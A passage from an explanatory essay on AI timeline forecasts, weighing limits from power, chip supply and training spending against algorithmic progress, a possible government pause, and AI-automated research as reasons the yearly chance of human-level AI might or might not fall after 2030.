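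2.5⁴ ≈ 39 percent in 2030 and 2.5⁵ ≈ 98 percent in 2031

Fourfold growth therefore has to end by about 2030 on these assumptions, even if nobody opposes building the power stations. Starting from a tenth of a percent would delay this by only two and a half years.

Chip supply could become a limit sooner. The IEA lists shortages of memory and chip packaging (the step that joins processors to their memory) and delays in connecting data centres to the grid. Factories in Taiwan make most of the world's advanced AI chips, so a war there could cut supply for years. The AI Impacts date of 2047 does not account for this risk.

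Spending on the largest training runs has grown by a factor of about 2.5 a year. If a run cost $1 billion in 2025, as Cotra assumed in 2020, the same growth would raise the cost to about $240 billion in 2031 and $600 billion in 2032. She put the limit at one percent of American GDP, which is about $300 billion.

Companies could pay such sums only out of very large revenues. So far revenue has grown faster than outsiders expected. Todd, citing data from Epoch AI, puts the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic at $100 billion in July 2026, already above the $90 billion that superforecasters had expected by the end of the year. But AI Forecast Ledger's *The Wire* (2026) cites a TechCrunch report that OpenAI's revenue is $20 billion below the company's earlier projections. If investors lost confidence, they could stop funding new data centres within months. Installed chips would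 keep running and researchers would keep their algorithms, so a financial crash would probably delay progress for some years without ending it.

Progress may also depend less on larger training runs than these limits suggest. Lifland and Kokotajlo estimated in February 2026 that no leading company had done a training run substantially larger than the one for GPT-4.5, which was released a year earlier. Capabilities still improved faster during that year, and better algorithms compensated for much of the missing growth in run size.

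### Would better algorithms keep coming?

Researchers disagree about which inputs matter most to AI progress. In the 2023 survey, Grace and colleagues asked how much slower the past decade's progress would have been with half as much of each input. Respondents thought that a smaller fall in computing costs would have slowed AI most, and less algorithmic progress or less effort by researchers least. Anthropic later attributed most of the progress to algorithms, which suggests that the respondents had the order wrong, at least for recent years.

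If the supply of chips grows slowly in the 2030s, the number of experiments researchers can run will also grow slowly, and the easier improvements will already have been made. The number of human researchers can't multiply every few years either. Lifland and Kokotajlo expect growth in both training compute and human research labour to slow. When they included this slowdown in their February forecast, the stretched version of the AI 2027 scenario, which had fallen between late 2027 and mid-2029, moved to between mid-2028 and mid-2030.

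### A deliberate slowdown

Governments could stop progress more abruptly than a power shortage could. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports that more than half of the AI researchers surveyed favoured slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced systems. Lifland and his colleagues also call for an industry-wide pause, followed by an international agreement, because they don't think companies will be able to make a superhuman researcher safe in time. Their early dates are partly a warning about what happens if nobody acts.

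As of early December 2026, the US Congress had passed no law that would halt AI research. According to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet*, three proposals would let the government block dangerous models, but that is a much weaker measure than a halt to research. A pause in one country would also leave companies elsewhere free to continue. A halt becomes harder to enforce every year, because better algorithms reduce the number of chips a secret project needs. An agreement between the United States and China could still delay human-level AI by many years. The probability of such an agreement depends on politics, and none of the forecasting models described here includes an estimate of it.

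### Why the yearly chance might fall after 2030

If growth in computing power, spending and the number of researchers slows around 2030, the chance of reaching human-level AI in any one year should fall afterwards, even though the machines keep improving.

Suppose a forecaster doesn't know how much effective compute human-level AI requires. She gives a 60 percent chance that the next 12 factors of ten will be enough and spreads it evenly, so each factor of ten gets 5 percentage points. Effective compute has recently grown about 16-fold a year, or 1.2 factors of ten. Suppose growth slows to twofold a year after 2030, or 0.3 factors of ten.

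| Period | Factors of ten covered | Chance of success in the period | Chance per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 to 2030 | 4 × 1.2 = 4.8 | 24% | 6 points |
| 2030 to 2050 | 20 × 0.3 = 6 | 30% | 1.5 points |

Four years of fast growth contribute almost as much as the twenty slow years that follow. Under these assumptions the 2030s look disappointing, but the chance of human-level AI by 2050 is still 54 percent, because doubling every year for twenty years gives a factor of about a million. The limits on power, chips and money are therefore a much better argument against human-level AI in 2032 than against human-level AI by 2050. A sceptic about 2050 needs a different argument, for example that today's methods lack something more effective compute can't supply.

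Supporters of early dates reply that AI itself will replace the missing researchers. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, argues that METR's twofold figure is more impressive than it sounds. Better algorithms are only one source of growth in effective compute. If they normally supply 58 percent of it, and the rest doesn't speed up, then doubling the total requires algorithms to improve *m* times as fast, where

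0.42 + 0.58*m* = 2, so *m* ≈ 2.7

Researchers' labour is only one input to better algorithms. If labour and computing for experiments matter equally, and computing stays fixed, labour has to increase about sevenfold (2.7 squared) for algorithms to improve 2.7 times as fast. Cotra gives a range of fourfold to ninefold, then raises her estimate to perhaps tenfold because faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner. Anthropic's employees informally report a speed-up of about twelvefold.

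If AI labour keeps multiplying at close to this rate, progress in algorithms could more than make up for slower growth in computing power, and the fall after 2030 would not happen. Cotra says that a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. Mowshowitz (2026) adds in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR observed no bottleneck or strong diminishing returns that would prevent further acceleration.

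But METR was looking about a year ahead, and a shortage of chips for experiments could still slow automated research after that. Cotra's own reasoning also gives a reason to doubt a long acceleration. As ideas get harder to find, the speed-up from AI has to keep growing just to hold progress at twice its old speed, and it has to grow faster still for progress to accelerate.

The slowdown and the feedback from automated research would matter at different times. The later limits on human labour and training runs would hardly matter if AI took over AI research before 2030, but would apply in full if it didn't. Lifland's August forecast for the Automated Coder combined both possibilities. It added about 15 percentage points of probability a year between June 2027 and January 2030, and about one point a year between 2030 and 2070. The figures calculated from LEAP's medians show no such change,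 staying between one and two points a year from 2026 to 2065. Combining medians can hide early peaks in individual forecasts, but if most of the panel's experts had expected automated research to succeed or fail within a few years, more of their probability would fall before 2039.
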